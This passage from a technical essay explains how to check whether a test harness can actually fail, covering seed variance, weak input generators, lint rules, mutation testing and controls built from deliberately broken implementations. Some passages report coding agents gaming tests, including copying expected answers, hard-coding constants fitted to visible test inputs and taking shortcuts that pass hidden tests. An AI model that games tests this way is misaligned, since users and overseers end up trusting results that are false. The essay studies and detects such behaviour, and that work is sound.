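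In a separate experiment, Roth measured a gain of 0.045 from ten seeds, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the set-up. The gain also shrinks as datasets grow, from 0.137 with 50 rows of data to 0.059 with 2,000 and 0.007 with 5,000. We would expect a decline from the arithmetic, but the figures for 5,000 rows and above come from a different group of datasets, so exactly where the gain fades is uncertain.

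Tests of language models are often small enough for chance to affect the results. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models on mathematics tests with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests has only 30 questions, so one more right answer adds more than three points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Newer models have overtaken all nine, but a 30-question test measures them just as coarsely.

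With hosted models, a fixed seed may not even make the run repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. The score from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the pass. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which in theory removes randomness from the model's choice of words.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one task in September 2026. Results varied more between identical runs than between the six combinations' averages. When they compared combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Their runs had seed numbers, but these were only labels that no code read. A line like `SEED = 42` in a user's script can also have no effect, so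 the model should check that something uses it.

Some results barely depend on the seed. *DERELAB* (2026) tested eight models on 20 separately seeded sets of reasoning questions and found no significant differences between the sets. So a model shouldn't assume that an unexplained seed produced the user's result. It should also notice what the seed changes. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) found very small differences across three seeds, but reports that all three runs used the same test items and that the choice of items is the larger source of uncertainty.

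### Inputs that hide the error under every seed

The second line of Defect D makes every target a sum of six numbers from the list, so a function that always returns `True` passes regardless of the seed or the number of cases. In the formula, this function's *q* is zero on these inputs. A function that tries only selections of exactly six numbers also passes, although it ignores 3,172 of the 4,096 possible selections.

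Fixing this by drawing the target at random between 1 and the list's total creates the opposite problem. Twelve numbers have at most 4,096 different subset sums, while their total averages about six million, so fewer than one target in a thousand is reachable. A function that always returns `False` would pass all thousand cases under about half of seeds.

Professional benchmarks have had similar faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of airline customer service that included deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The test counted an empty response to these requests as a success. An agent that did nothing scored 38%, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time.

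The closest parallel to Defect D comes from work on GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. *KernelBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models write these kernels, checks each one on five random inputs. The paper tested whether five was enough by running 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs. Fifty passed on every input, 19 returned wrong values on every input, and none was right on some inputs and wrong on others, so the extra inputs changed no verdicts.

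That is reasonable evidence against a lucky seed, but all the inputs came from the same generator. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this generator produces only numbers between 0 and 1. ReLU, a common operation, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, so a kernel that omits it gives exactly the right answers on every input, whatever the seed.

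Du and colleagues introduced faults into correct kernels and kept 7,384 broken versions that at least one valid input could expose. The five official inputs caught 83.1% of them. Two inputs per problem, selected using these results, caught 98.0%, but that figure overstates how well they work because they were tested on the same faults used to choose them. On faults held back from the selection, they caught 94.8%, still much better than the official five.

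Ordinary random inputs were still useful, since 90 of the faults showed up only on them. Harsher inputs can also make correct code fail. A published recipe that Du and colleagues reconstructed used values so extreme that rounding errors made it reject correct kernels 107 times. Whole-number problems such as subset sum avoid these errors if the code uses Python's exact integers.

### Small, easy and familiar inputs

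On the example's lists of twelve numbers, even a `solve` that tries every selection is fast, so the harness can't distinguish it from a polynomial-time algorithm. Fixed input sizes can also leave whole sections of code unused. The official *KernelBench* sizes divide evenly into the blocks the processor works on, so the code that handles a partial block never runs. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, faults at such boundaries went undetected 22.9% of the time.

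A stricter check can change many verdicts. The verifier in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) rejected 1,487 kernels that the standard check, which uses five random inputs and fixed sizes, had accepted. It accepted only 14 that the standard check had rejected. One of the rejected kernels returned an undefined result for an input of a million, which is an ordinary value. The stricter check also enforces memory rules that the standard one ignores, so not all 1,487 kernels gave wrong answers.

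Hard cases sometimes disappear through a filter:

```python
if len(set(nums)) < len(nums):
    continue                      # skips lists with repeated numbers
```

A filter that skips lists with repeats is fair if the user claims only that `solve` works on lists without them. If the claim covers all lists, the filter leaves out inputs that are likely to reveal errors. The model should compare every `continue`, size limit and hand-picked example with the claim as the user stated it.

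The implementation's author may also have seen the test inputs. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports four problems where models had the test's inputs in their prompt and wrote kernels that exploited them. One kernel contained a constant that was correct only for the sizes in the test. When the inputs were removed from the prompt, the new kernels no longer did this. A chatbot could exploit the inputs in the same way if a user pastes in the harness and asks for a `solve` that passes.

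In machine learning, the usual version of this problem is test data that also appears in the training data. Roth cites a running survey that lists 648 papers across 30 fields with this or a related kind of leakage. When Roth copied test rows into the training data, the most flexible methods gained the most because they can memorise individual rows. The model should look for duplicates and check whether the script splits the data before or after it adds any copies.

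A program can be tuned too closely to its evaluation set even when that set shares no data with the training set. The agents studied by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used an evaluation set from 2006 to improve a program that predicts flight delays. On unseen flights from 2007, the improved programs kept only a third of their gain.

### Choosing better seeds and inputs

The following code replaces both parts of Defect D:

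```python
seed = secrets.randbits(128)
print("seed", seed)
rng = random.Random(seed)
cases = []
for i in range(1000):
    nums = [rng.randint(1, 10**6) for _ in range(12)]
    target = sum(rng.sample(nums, rng.randint(0, 12)))
    if i % 2:
        target += 1                       # now usually unreachable
    cases.append((nums, target, brute_force(nums, target)))
assert 400 < sum(expected for _, _, expected in cases) < 600
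```

NumPy recommends `secrets.randbits` for drawing a seed. Printing the seed lets anyone repeat the run by putting the number back in. The last line confirms that both answers are common. The code also gives the harness its own generator. The original shares Python's global one with `solve`, so if `solve` resets it on every call, the harness could test the same list repeatedly.

The person or model checking the claim should draw the seed after the user has stopped changing `solve`. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes an automated system that takes a similar step before submitting a kernel. It repeats the correctness check with many seeds on the exact file it will submit. If one seed produces a confirmed wrong answer, the claim is false however many others pass. Discarding that seed and drawing another would mean choosing the seed based on its result.

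When reporting a score, users should give the results from every seed, with the average and the spread. Ten seeds is a sensible minimum, but detecting a small difference takes more. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that they would need 39 to 113 runs of each combination to distinguish the agents they compared. Users may keep the best seed when they want the best model rather than a fair comparison, which Bethard counts as a safe use. They should then report a score from data that wasn't used to choose the seed.

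A harness that uses random cases also needs some deliberately chosen ones. *RESOLVE* (2026), a system for checking kernels, draws inputs from ten families, such as sparse data, ties and awkward magnitudes, and seeds them so that it can replay any run. For subset sum, a comparable set would include repeated numbers, a target of 0, a target equal to the sum of all the numbers, and a list of even numbers with an odd target.

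Longer lists need a different oracle. The textbook table method can check a list of a hundred small numbers. Lists tend to be hardest when each number has about as many binary digits as the list has entries, and for sixty such numbers neither method is practical. The harness can still make a target by adding up a hidden selection, so a `False` is certainly wrong. It can also require `solve` to return its selection with every `True` and check the sum. If `solve` returns `False` for a target of unknown status, the harness can't check the answer, because nobody knows a short certificate that works for every unreachable target.

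## How reliable is reading alone?

A careful reader can work out whether the checks in most test harnesses can fail, but no procedure can do this for every harness. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether a given assertion could fail. We could add `assert False` as the last line of any program. That assertion fails exactly when the program gets to the end, so the checker would also determine whether the program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

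Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. A harness is a program that takes an implementation and returns a verdict. Some harnesses reject at least one implementation and others reject none, so no procedure can decide, for every harness, whether it ever rejects one.

The theorem rarely matters in practice. It rules out a method that always gives the right answer, but a reader only has to be right about the script at hand, and most test scripts are a short loop, a comparison and a message. A reader could get stuck on a script that raises an error only if a long search finds a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture. In that case, the model should say that it can't tell from reading alone. The more practical concern is how often linters and language models get ordinary code wrong.

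### Lint rules and a dummy program

The most detailed set of lint rules for empty tests comes from *ProgramBench*, a benchmark released in May 2026. Models must rebuild 200 existing programs, such as the SQLite database, from the finished program and its documentation. The benchmark scores them with tests that record what each original program does and require the rebuilt one to do the same. A coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 assembled 248,853 of these tests, writing about 80% itself and taking the rest from the projects' own test suites.

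The linter has 21 rules at three levels of severity:

| Severity | Rules | What they flag |
|---|---|---|
| High: a trivially wrong program would probably pass | 14 | No assertions; an empty body; `assert True` or `or True`; an exit code as the only check; a list of acceptable exit codes; an `or` between two outcomes; an `if` that asserts with no `else`; an `if` and an `else` that both assert; a swallowed error; nothing but checks of exit codes, lengths or digits; a search for fewer than 15 characters; three faults in the use of reference files |
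| Medium: weak, but perhaps not empty | 6 | Assertions only inside a loop, with no length check before it; `any()` or `all()` on a list that may be empty; a minimum length as the only check; any other minimum-length check; a check that a file exists but not what it contains; only negative assertions |
| Low | 1 | A missing or very short note headed "CATCHES" |

The agent had to revise every test that the linter flagged or that failed on the original program. At the end, the pipeline discarded any test that didn't pass consistently on the original or that passed on a trivially incorrect dummy program.

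With these quality checks, the dummy passed an average of 3.7% of a task's tests, down from 18.5% without them. Four leading models of the time also scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the new tests, but their ranking stayed the same. The paper takes this as a sign that the assertions had become stricter, not just harder by accident.

The paper's main text attributes the fall from 18.5% to 3.7% to the linter, but its appendix describes adding both the linter and feedback from running the tests on the original and dummy programs. The published comparison adds both at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reading the code. Even with both, some empty tests got through, and the final clean-up removed tests from 24 of the tasks.

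Judging by their descriptions, such rules clearly cover only one of the five defects in the subset-sum harness, the swallowed error. The rule for trivially true assertions lists `assert True` and `or True` but not asserted tuples, which need a rule like Pylint's. No rule traces a patched name, or checks how the script built its targets or whether the last `print` depends on anything.

The rules would also raise false alarms. The harness's only assertion is inside a loop with no length check before it, which matches a medium-severity rule, but the loop always runs a thousand times. The repaired summary works by collecting failures in a list and setting the exit code, but it breaks a high-severity rule because it contains no `assert` statement. An `or` between two outcomes is nearly always a weakness in *ProgramBench*, where the original program gives one answer, but it may be correct in a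 user's harness if the problem has several right answers.

A lint warning is therefore a good reason to look at a line, but the model still has to work out whether a wrong answer could pass the check there. The lowest-ranked rule may be the most useful one to adopt. Its "CATCHES" note presumably names the fault that the test should detect, and anyone who can't write that note for an assertion has reason to suspect that the assertion detects nothing.

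### How often do models reject correct code?

A language model can follow a patch from the bottom of a file to the top, which these lint rules don't do. But it makes mistakes of its own, many of them false alarms.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on more than 700 short programming tasks. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one, and the model had to judge from the written description whether each program did its job, without running it. One prompt asked only for yes or no. A second also asked for a reason, and a third asked for a reason and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. These are the results of the first and third prompts on HumanEval, a standard set of Python tasks:

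| Model | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | With reason and fix | Buggy programs accepted: verdict only | With reason and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 2% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 34% | 9% | 5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 49% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 84% | 17% | 6% |

Every model became stricter on these tasks when asked for more than a verdict, catching a few more bugs but raising many more false alarms. On MBPP, a larger set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 36% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 88% when also asked to explain and repair.

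How often a rejection is correct depends on how common bugs are. If half of all programs are buggy, GPT-4o's verdict-only rejections on HumanEval would be right about 79% of the time. If one in ten is buggy, they would be right about 29% of the time, and rejections made with the longest prompt would be right only 13% of the time. Nobody knows what share of the harnesses that users bring to a chatbot are empty, so we can't assume that a model's suspicion is usually correct.

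All five models are well behind current ones, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. The results may show that a model is more likely to find a fault when the prompt also asks for a correction. They don't show that thinking first makes judgement worse, because the prompts asked for the verdict before the reason.

The reasons the models gave will probably stay relevant longer than the rates. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. Of these, 48% were claims of a logic error, often without an example that would show it. Another 14% were complaints that the program broke a requirement that wasn't in the description, 13% were claims of a boundary mistake, such as `<` in place of `<=`, and 12% were misreadings of the description.

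A model inspecting a harness can easily make the same mistakes. If the user claims only that `solve` works on positive whole numbers, "the harness doesn't test negative numbers" is an invented requirement. "The comparison logic looks unreliable" is a complaint without an example.

So for each objection, the model should quote the exact line and name a wrong implementation that would still pass. For defect D, it can quote `target = sum(random.sample(nums, 6))` and name a function that returns `True` for everything. To say that a comparison is sound, the model should give a wrong answer that would fail it, such as `False` for the list 3, 9, 14 and the target 17. If it can't produce either example, it should report that it is unsure.

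### Comments, names and earlier results

A harness usually comes with a lot of text that doesn't affect its verdict, such as comments, function names, a README, and often a message from the user saying that everything passed. Two studies measured how much such text can change a model's judgement when the code stays the same.

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave three models pairs of programs, repairs or unit tests, 5,352 pairs in all, and asked which of the two was better. One item in each pair was correct and the other was wrong. The researchers then attached short notes to the items. On the hardest repair tasks, a small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the correct program 43% of the time without a note, and 62% of the time when a note called that program a refined revision "edited for clarity and correctness". When the same note described the wrong program, accuracy fell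 from 55% to 37%. (The starting figures differ because the model also tended to favour whichever program came second.)

A larger GPT model's accuracy at picking the correct unit test also fell, from 77% to 63%, when a note mentioned one candidate's rich formatting and engaging trivia.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with wording closer to what a user might write. Eight models looked for security flaws in 435 flawed C and C++ samples, 435 harmless counterparts, and flawed Java and Python code. The researchers changed only the sentence or two that introduced each sample. Telling the models that an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE instead of VULNERABLE lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate for the C and C++ flaws by 28 percentage points and Llama 3.3's by 41, but raised GPT-5.2's by 9.

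Claude still scored 10 points lower when told, in a milder sentence, that the code had passed its pre-merge security checks than when told that it had not. "1000/1000 PASSED" is a very similar statement.

The wording of the request also mattered. All eight models found more flaws when asked to identify violations of secure coding guidelines than when asked to verify that the code followed them. For Claude, the difference was 17 points. A user who writes "please verify my test script" is using the kind of wording that led the models to find fewer flaws.

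Telling the models to be suspicious did not fix this. They labeled more samples "vulnerable" but got no better at telling flawed samples from harmless ones. Across all these conditions, the share of harmless samples that a model flagged rose almost exactly as fast as the share of flawed ones. In one condition, GPT-5.2 changed its verdict on nine flawed samples from safe to vulnerable, which counted as nine improvements. It had found the real flaw in only two of them. Two more explanations were partly right, and the other five described a problem that wasn't there.

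These samples were very hard for the models. Half the samples were flawed and only about half of the models' warnings were correct, which is about what guessing would give, so a stray sentence could easily change the verdict. It should be harder to persuade a model to overlook a tuple inside an assertion. Shahriar and colleagues found that flaws with an obvious pattern were less affected than flaws that require following values through the program. When they varied the description of the code's author, the average shift was about 9 points for flaws with an obvious pattern and 17 for the others. By analogy, verdicts on the patched oracle and the choice of targets are the most likely to be swayed, because the reader has to trace those defects through the code.

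Both studies support reading the code before the user's description of it. In a chat, the description usually arrives first, and the model can't undo having read it. A model that can start a fresh conversation or a second agent can pass on only the files and ask what wrong answer would make each check fail. Neither study tested this remedy, but it takes little extra work.

Comments and names need similar treatment. In the subset-sum harness, the name `brute_force` and the comment beside it stop being accurate once the patch takes effect. One way to discount them is to work from a copy with the comments deleted and the functions renamed, including any names inside quotation marks. With `brute_force` renamed to `f` and `solve` to `g`, the end of the script becomes:

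```python
with patch("__main__.f", g):
    run_tests()
```

The loop now compares `f(nums, target)` with `g(nums, target)`, and it is much harder to overlook that `f` has become `g`.

### Comparing a claim with its code

None of these studies has a model judge whether a test harness can fail, or whether it tests what the user claims. The nearest task with published measurements is finding mismatches between a scientific paper and its code. For *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches from GitHub issues and reproducibility studies, and used GPT-5 to plant another 543 in research code. In one real case, the code squeezed two quantities into the range from 0 to 1, a step that the paper's formula didn't include.

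Twenty-two models received papers with their code and were asked to list the discrepancies between the two. The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the real discrepancies. GPT-5 found 70% of the planted ones, although it had an advantage because it had written them.

Most of what the models reported was correct. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the reports on 20 papers by hand and pooled every valid mismatch that anyone had found, 129 in total. GPT-5 had found 51% of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro had found 41%, and 95% of its reports were correct.

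This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in Jin and Chen's study, where models caught most bugs but rejected a lot of good code. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but the form of the question may explain part of the difference. A yes-or-no question requires a verdict on every program, while a model asked for discrepancies has nothing to report unless it can point to two conflicting passages, which is another reason to quote lines.

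Some mismatches were much easier to find than others. Models did best when the paper described a step that the code left out, and worst when the code contained an important step that the paper never mentioned. The subset-sum example has both kinds. The user claims a polynomial running time but the harness never measures time, which is the easier mismatch to find. The harness also builds every target from exactly six numbers, which is harder to notice because nothing in the claim would prompt a reader to look for it.

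When the researchers withheld the paper from the models, recall on the real mismatches fell by an average of 19 percentage points, or about half, even though many repositories contain a summary of the paper and the models may have seen some of the papers in training. Reading the code first is sensible, but a model that never compared it with the claim would miss a lot.

A user's script is probably easier to check in one respect, because most harnesses are far shorter than the study's inputs. The median paper and its code came to about 57,000 tokens (word fragments), and performance fell as the input grew. But the study deliberately excluded ordinary bugs, so it provides little evidence about whether models would notice an assert on a tuple or a swallowed error.

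Results improved quickly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, retested the 92 real mismatches with newer models and a team of agents. Some agents start from the paper and look for each claim in the code, while others start from the code and look for each important step in the paper. The table shows the results with GPT-5.4, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Method | Mismatches found (of 92) | False alarms |
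|---|---|---|
| One model | 54 | 5 |
| One model, told to check in both directions | 59 | 11 |
| Several agents, checking in both directions | 69 | 24 |
| *Dude* | 74 | 5 |

The third row shows that simply looking harder raises more false alarms. Liu and colleagues traced these to two habits. Agents read a specific method into a general statement, then reported a mismatch when the code didn't use it. They also reported trivial details, such as set-up code, that no paper would mention. To address the first habit, *Dude* has a paper-side agent and a code-side agent re-examine disputed findings for up to two rounds. To address the second, it discards details that don't matter to that particular paper. Without this filter, it found one more mismatch but raised 26 false alarms instead of 5.

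The same two-way check works on a harness. The model looks for a line that tests each part of the claim. It also considers whether the user would accept each restriction on the inputs as part of the claim. Just telling one model to check in both directions doubled its false alarms, so each finding should cite both the user's own words and the line of code. The model should also drop findings that wouldn't change what a pass means, such as the choice of `combinations` over another way of listing selections.

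### Reading compared with running more tests

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared reading programs with running extra tests as ways of catching programs that pass their tests without solving the problem. Coding agents worked on hard programming problems in a folder that contained most of the tests, so they could cheat, for instance by copying the expected answers into their programs. The researchers held back up to ten tests per problem to use as the extra tests. Separately, model judges read the problem and the finished program and classified the program as cheating, a shortcut or a legitimate attempt.

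On clearly specified problems, the GPT-5 judge caught every known case and wrongly flagged one legitimate program, which had an adjustable setting. GPT-4.1 and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors. The held-out tests were less accurate. Three programs by Claude Code passed every test, including the held-out ones, with a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem. A few honest programs failed a single held-out test because they were slow or missed an unusual case.

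The evidence is thin. The judges had only 12 confirmed examples of cheating to find, and they may have missed others, because the researchers checked only some of the unflagged programs. The judges made more mistakes on problems with unfair tests, though many of those cases were debatable.

Still, GPT-4o did much better here than in Jin and Chen's study. Here, it raised no false alarms and missed one case on the clearly specified problems. In Jin and Chen's study, it was asked whether short programs were correct and rejected at least a quarter of the good ones. Copied answers and a fixed output for large inputs can be seen directly in the code, whereas correctness depends on everything the program does. Many harness faults are also directly visible, so models can probably answer "which line lets a wrong answer through?" more reliably than "is this a good test?"

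Reading also has an advantage in cases like the three shortcuts that passed the hidden tests. Those tests came from the same pool as the visible ones and had the same gaps. Extra cases from defect D's generator would likewise have the same gaps as the original cases. A model can find this kind of gap without running anything, by reading how the script chooses its inputs.

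## What happens when the harness is given a deliberately broken implementation?

After reading a harness, the reader can predict, for example, that it would print PASSED for a function that always returns `True`. They can test the prediction by putting that function where the harness expects the user's `solve` and running the script. For the subset-sum harness this takes a few minutes, and the result doesn't depend on whether the reader understood Python's rules about tuples and patches.

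### The procedure

1. Copy the user's whole folder and leave the harness in the copy unchanged. An edited harness only shows what the edited version does.
2. Replace the implementation with a version that is certainly wrong.
3. Write down the expected verdict, and the expected reason for it.
4. Run the copy in a sandbox with a time limit.
5. Confirm that the harness called the broken version.
6. Compare the output and the exit code with the prediction.

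For the subset-sum harness, only `solver.py` has to change:

```python
# solver.py, in the copied folder
import atexit
calls = 0

def solve(nums, target):
    global calls
    calls += 1
    return True

atexit.register(lambda: print("broken solve ran", calls, "times"))
```

The last line makes Python print the number of calls when the program ends. If the count is zero, the harness may have imported another copy of `solver.py`, or a patch may have replaced `solve`. If the harness runs `solve` in separate processes, each has its own counter, so writing a line to a file is safer. In the original harness, the count is 2,000 for 1,000 cases because defect B sends the oracle's calls to `solve` as well, so someone who missed the patch while reading could find it from the count.

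The model predicts the result before the run because a surprising result is easy to explain away afterwards. If it expected a failed comparison on the first case and gets a `ModuleNotFoundError`, the harness has rejected the broken implementation, but for a reason unrelated to the implementation's answers.

Hill, who tested a program for checking evidence files, got this step wrong. A script that was supposed to alter one of the files had the wrong file name, so it altered nothing. The checker then accepted the original, valid evidence, and the output looked like a newly discovered fault.

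### A version that must pass

A harness that rejects everything also rejects the broken version, so the experiment needs a second run with an implementation known to be correct. The harness should reject the broken version (the negative control) and pass the correct one (the positive control).

One of Hill's tests shows why both are necessary. It was meant to run the checker on sixteen altered sets of evidence, but the checker never started. Every run ended with exit code 127, and because the test counted any nonzero code as a refusal, it reported that the checker had refused all sixteen. Months later, a wrong path produced the same false result with exit code 2. That time Hill also tested a valid set of evidence, and its failure revealed the problem.

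A suitable positive control for subset sum is a function that builds the set of all reachable sums:

```python
def solve(nums, target):
    sums = {0}
    for n in nums:
        sums |= {s + n for s in sums}
    return target in sums
```

Copying `brute_force` into `solver.py` would be quicker but less useful, because the harness would be comparing the oracle with a copy of itself. The function above works differently, so agreement between the two on a thousand cases would be some evidence that both are right.

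The two runs have four possible outcomes:

| Correct version | Broken version | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Rejected | The harness can tell these two apart, provided it rejected the broken one for the expected reason |
| Passes | Passes | The harness can't detect this fault |
| Rejected | Rejected | Neither result means much yet. The harness may not have started, the oracle may be wrong, or the "correct" version may break a requirement the user never stated |
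| Rejected | Passes | A condition may be reversed, the expected answers may come from faulty code, or someone may have mixed up the two files |

Controls can also guard a single test case. In *Doc2Harness*, one test checks that a coding agent's software won't read a forbidden file through a link. Its control opens the same link with a tool that the restriction doesn't cover. If the control also fails to read the file, the link may be broken, so the missing file contents are no evidence that the software blocked anything. Of the benchmark's 328 test cases, 130 have at least one such control, and passing a control earns no points.

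### Four broken versions of `solve`

A single broken implementation can miss a defect in the harness, so it helps to try several that are wrong in different ways. For subset sum, simple choices include a function that always returns `True`, one that always returns `False`, one that raises an error on every call, and a greedy solver.

The greedy solver goes through the numbers from largest to smallest, subtracts each one that still fits from the target, and returns `True` if it ends at exactly zero. For the list 5, 6, 9 and the target 11, it takes 9, has 2 left over and returns `False`, although 5 + 6 = 11. This solver is the most realistic of the four, because someone could easily believe that it works. For the list 3, 9, 14, it gives the right answer for every target, so it would pass a test that used only that list.

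The table shows the results for each version under three harnesses. The repaired harnesses count a crash as a failure, and failure counts that depend on random inputs are approximate.

| Version used as `solve` | Original harness | A, B, C and E repaired | All five repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always `True` | Passes | **Passes** | Rejected, about 500 failures |
| Always `False` | Passes | Rejected, 1,000 failures | Rejected, about 500 failures |
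| Greedy | Passes | Rejected, about 980 failures | Rejected, about 350 failures |
| Raises an error | Passes | Rejected, 1,000 failures | Rejected, 1,000 failures |
| Correct (positive control) | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The original harness prints "1000/1000 PASSED" five times. After four repairs, the function that always returns `True` still gets a perfect score because of defect D. Anyone who tried only the lower three broken versions would miss this and conclude that the harness was sound. Only the new inputs, about half of which have unreachable targets, expose the problem. For a yes-or-no problem, the model should always try both constant answers.

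The version that raises an error is the weakest test of the four. If the user deletes only the `try` and `except` lines, the first call crashes the script, so the harness rejects this version. But defects A and B are still there, and a `solve` that returned wrong answers without crashing would pass all thousand cases.

An exhaustive search is also worth trying. It gives only right answers but is slow, so it is a positive control for correctness and a negative control for speed. It passes all three harnesses because none of them measures time.

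### Mutation testing

*ProgramBench* uses the same idea when it discards tests that a trivially incorrect dummy program can pass. Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, is a more systematic form of it. A tool creates many mutants, which are copies of the program with one small change each, and runs the tests on all of them. If at least one test fails on a mutant, the tests have killed it. Otherwise, it survives.

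In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) presented the idea to working programmers as a way to save effort, arguing that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. Budd (1980), in his doctoral thesis at Yale, credits the idea to his adviser, Richard Lipton.

Suppose the user's `solve` tries every selection, using the same loop as the oracle:

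```python
for r in range(len(nums) + 1)
```

Changing `+ 1` to `+ 0` produces a mutant that never tries selecting the whole list. The mutant passes the harness under defect D, where every target is the sum of exactly six of the twelve numbers. It fails on the repaired inputs because about 38 of their targets equal the sum of the whole list.

Changing `+ 1` to `+ 2` has no effect. The loop now also looks for selections of thirteen numbers from a list of twelve, finds none, and gives the same answers as before. This is an equivalent mutant, and no test can kill it. Equivalent mutants are therefore left out of the usual measure of a test suite:

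mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

It is hard to know which mutants are equivalent to the original program. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) defined the standard precisely in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. A set of test inputs *D* meets it for a program *P* if *P* gives the right answer on every input in *D*, and every mutant either computes the same function as *P* or gives a different answer from *P* on at least one input in *D*. They pointed out that an automatic method for finding such a *D* would also decide whether any given mutant was equivalent to *P*, which no method can do for programs in general. In practice someone has to look at the surviving mutants, which is quick for a dozen mutants of a short function.

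The method rests on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that the program is correct or close to a correct one. The coupling effect is that inputs which expose the small faults will also expose the larger ones.

The first assumption is doubtful for claims like the one in the subset-sum example. It suits a professional who has typed `<` where `<=` belongs, but if the idea behind a new algorithm is wrong, a small edit may not fix it. No single small edit would repair the greedy solver, for example. A model should therefore include some wholly wrong versions along with any mutants.

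Budd and colleagues tested their system for FORTRAN programs with what they called "beat the system" experiments. A highly skilled subject, who knew all 25 errors in a set of 11 programs, tried to find inputs that killed all the mutants while the faulty program still gave right answers. The subject succeeded for only five of the errors. Any inputs that killed all the mutants would have exposed the other 20. Branch analysis, which requires the tests to follow each branch of the code, would have caught 8.

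That is a demanding test, because ordinary users don't try to hide their errors. But it involved few programs, and one person was the subject in most of the experiments. Three of the five errors that escaped were omissions, such as a missing clause in a condition, which small changes to existing code imitate poorly.

### Do small faults stand in for real ones?

Later researchers compared mutants with bugs that developers had found and fixed. They call a mutant "coupled" to a real bug if every test that kills the mutant also catches the bug (*The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches*, 2023).

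The best-known comparison of mutants with real faults used 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Just's *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* reports that test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after accounting for how much of the code the tests ran. According to Hill's summary, 73% of the faults were coupled to mutants made by common kinds of change, and 17% were coupled to no mutant.

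*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) also favours mutation testing. It analysed almost 15 million mutants and found them coupled with real, high-priority faults. The system it studied showed developers at most one mutant per line, because testing every possible mutant would have taken too much computation. Developers wrote stronger tests in response to the mutants they were shown.

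*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) is less encouraging. It compared 32,002 mutants, made by 31 kinds of change, with 144 real faults. Only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and 51% of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because this study graded the strength of the coupling. Still, we can learn little about any particular bug from most individual mutants, and a good score is better evidence when the mutants are many and varied.

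Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants resemble real faults but that faults planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones. A function that always returns `True` is an exception, because it is about as easy to detect as a fault can be. A harness that fails to reject it has a serious problem, but rejecting it is only weak evidence that the harness works.

### Functions that tests run but don't check

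Removing a function's whole body is cruder than making a small change to it, but often reveals more. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, did this to 28,808 methods (functions belonging to a class) in 21 open-source Java projects. The projects' tests ran every one of these methods. The researchers emptied each method in turn and, if it had to return a value, made it return fixed values, such as `true` and then `false`. A method counted as pseudo-tested if no test failed on any of its emptied versions.

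The study found 2,540 pseudo-tested methods, 9% of those examined. Every project had some, with rates from 1% to 46%. In the project with the highest rate, most of these methods belonged to a single class that writes descriptive data into medical images, and no test checked that the data were there.

Some of the faulty tests resemble the subset-sum harness. One project has a class that copies everything it receives to two outputs, and its test asserted that the two outputs were equal. With the copying code removed, both outputs were empty, so the test still passed. In another project, a test called a comparison function on a list of word pairs but had no assertion. When the researchers added one, they found that the first pair in the list was wrong.

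The 9% figure overstates how much of the code was dangerously untested. The researchers went through 101 pseudo-tested methods with developers from three projects, and the developers thought only 30 were worth more tests. But a user's harness exists to check one function, so if it still passes when that function is emptied, it doesn't do what it was written to do.

The definition is also lenient. With only defect D left in the harness, `solve` would not count as pseudo-tested, because the version that always returns `False` fails, even though the version that always returns `True` passes.

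### Why a crash earns the assertions no credit

A test suite can kill a mutant without any assertion failing. Vera-Pérez and colleagues describe a method in jsoup, a library for reading web pages. A standard tool made 69 mutants of the method, and the tests killed all of them because each one crashed the program. When the researchers removed the method's whole body, nothing crashed and no test failed.

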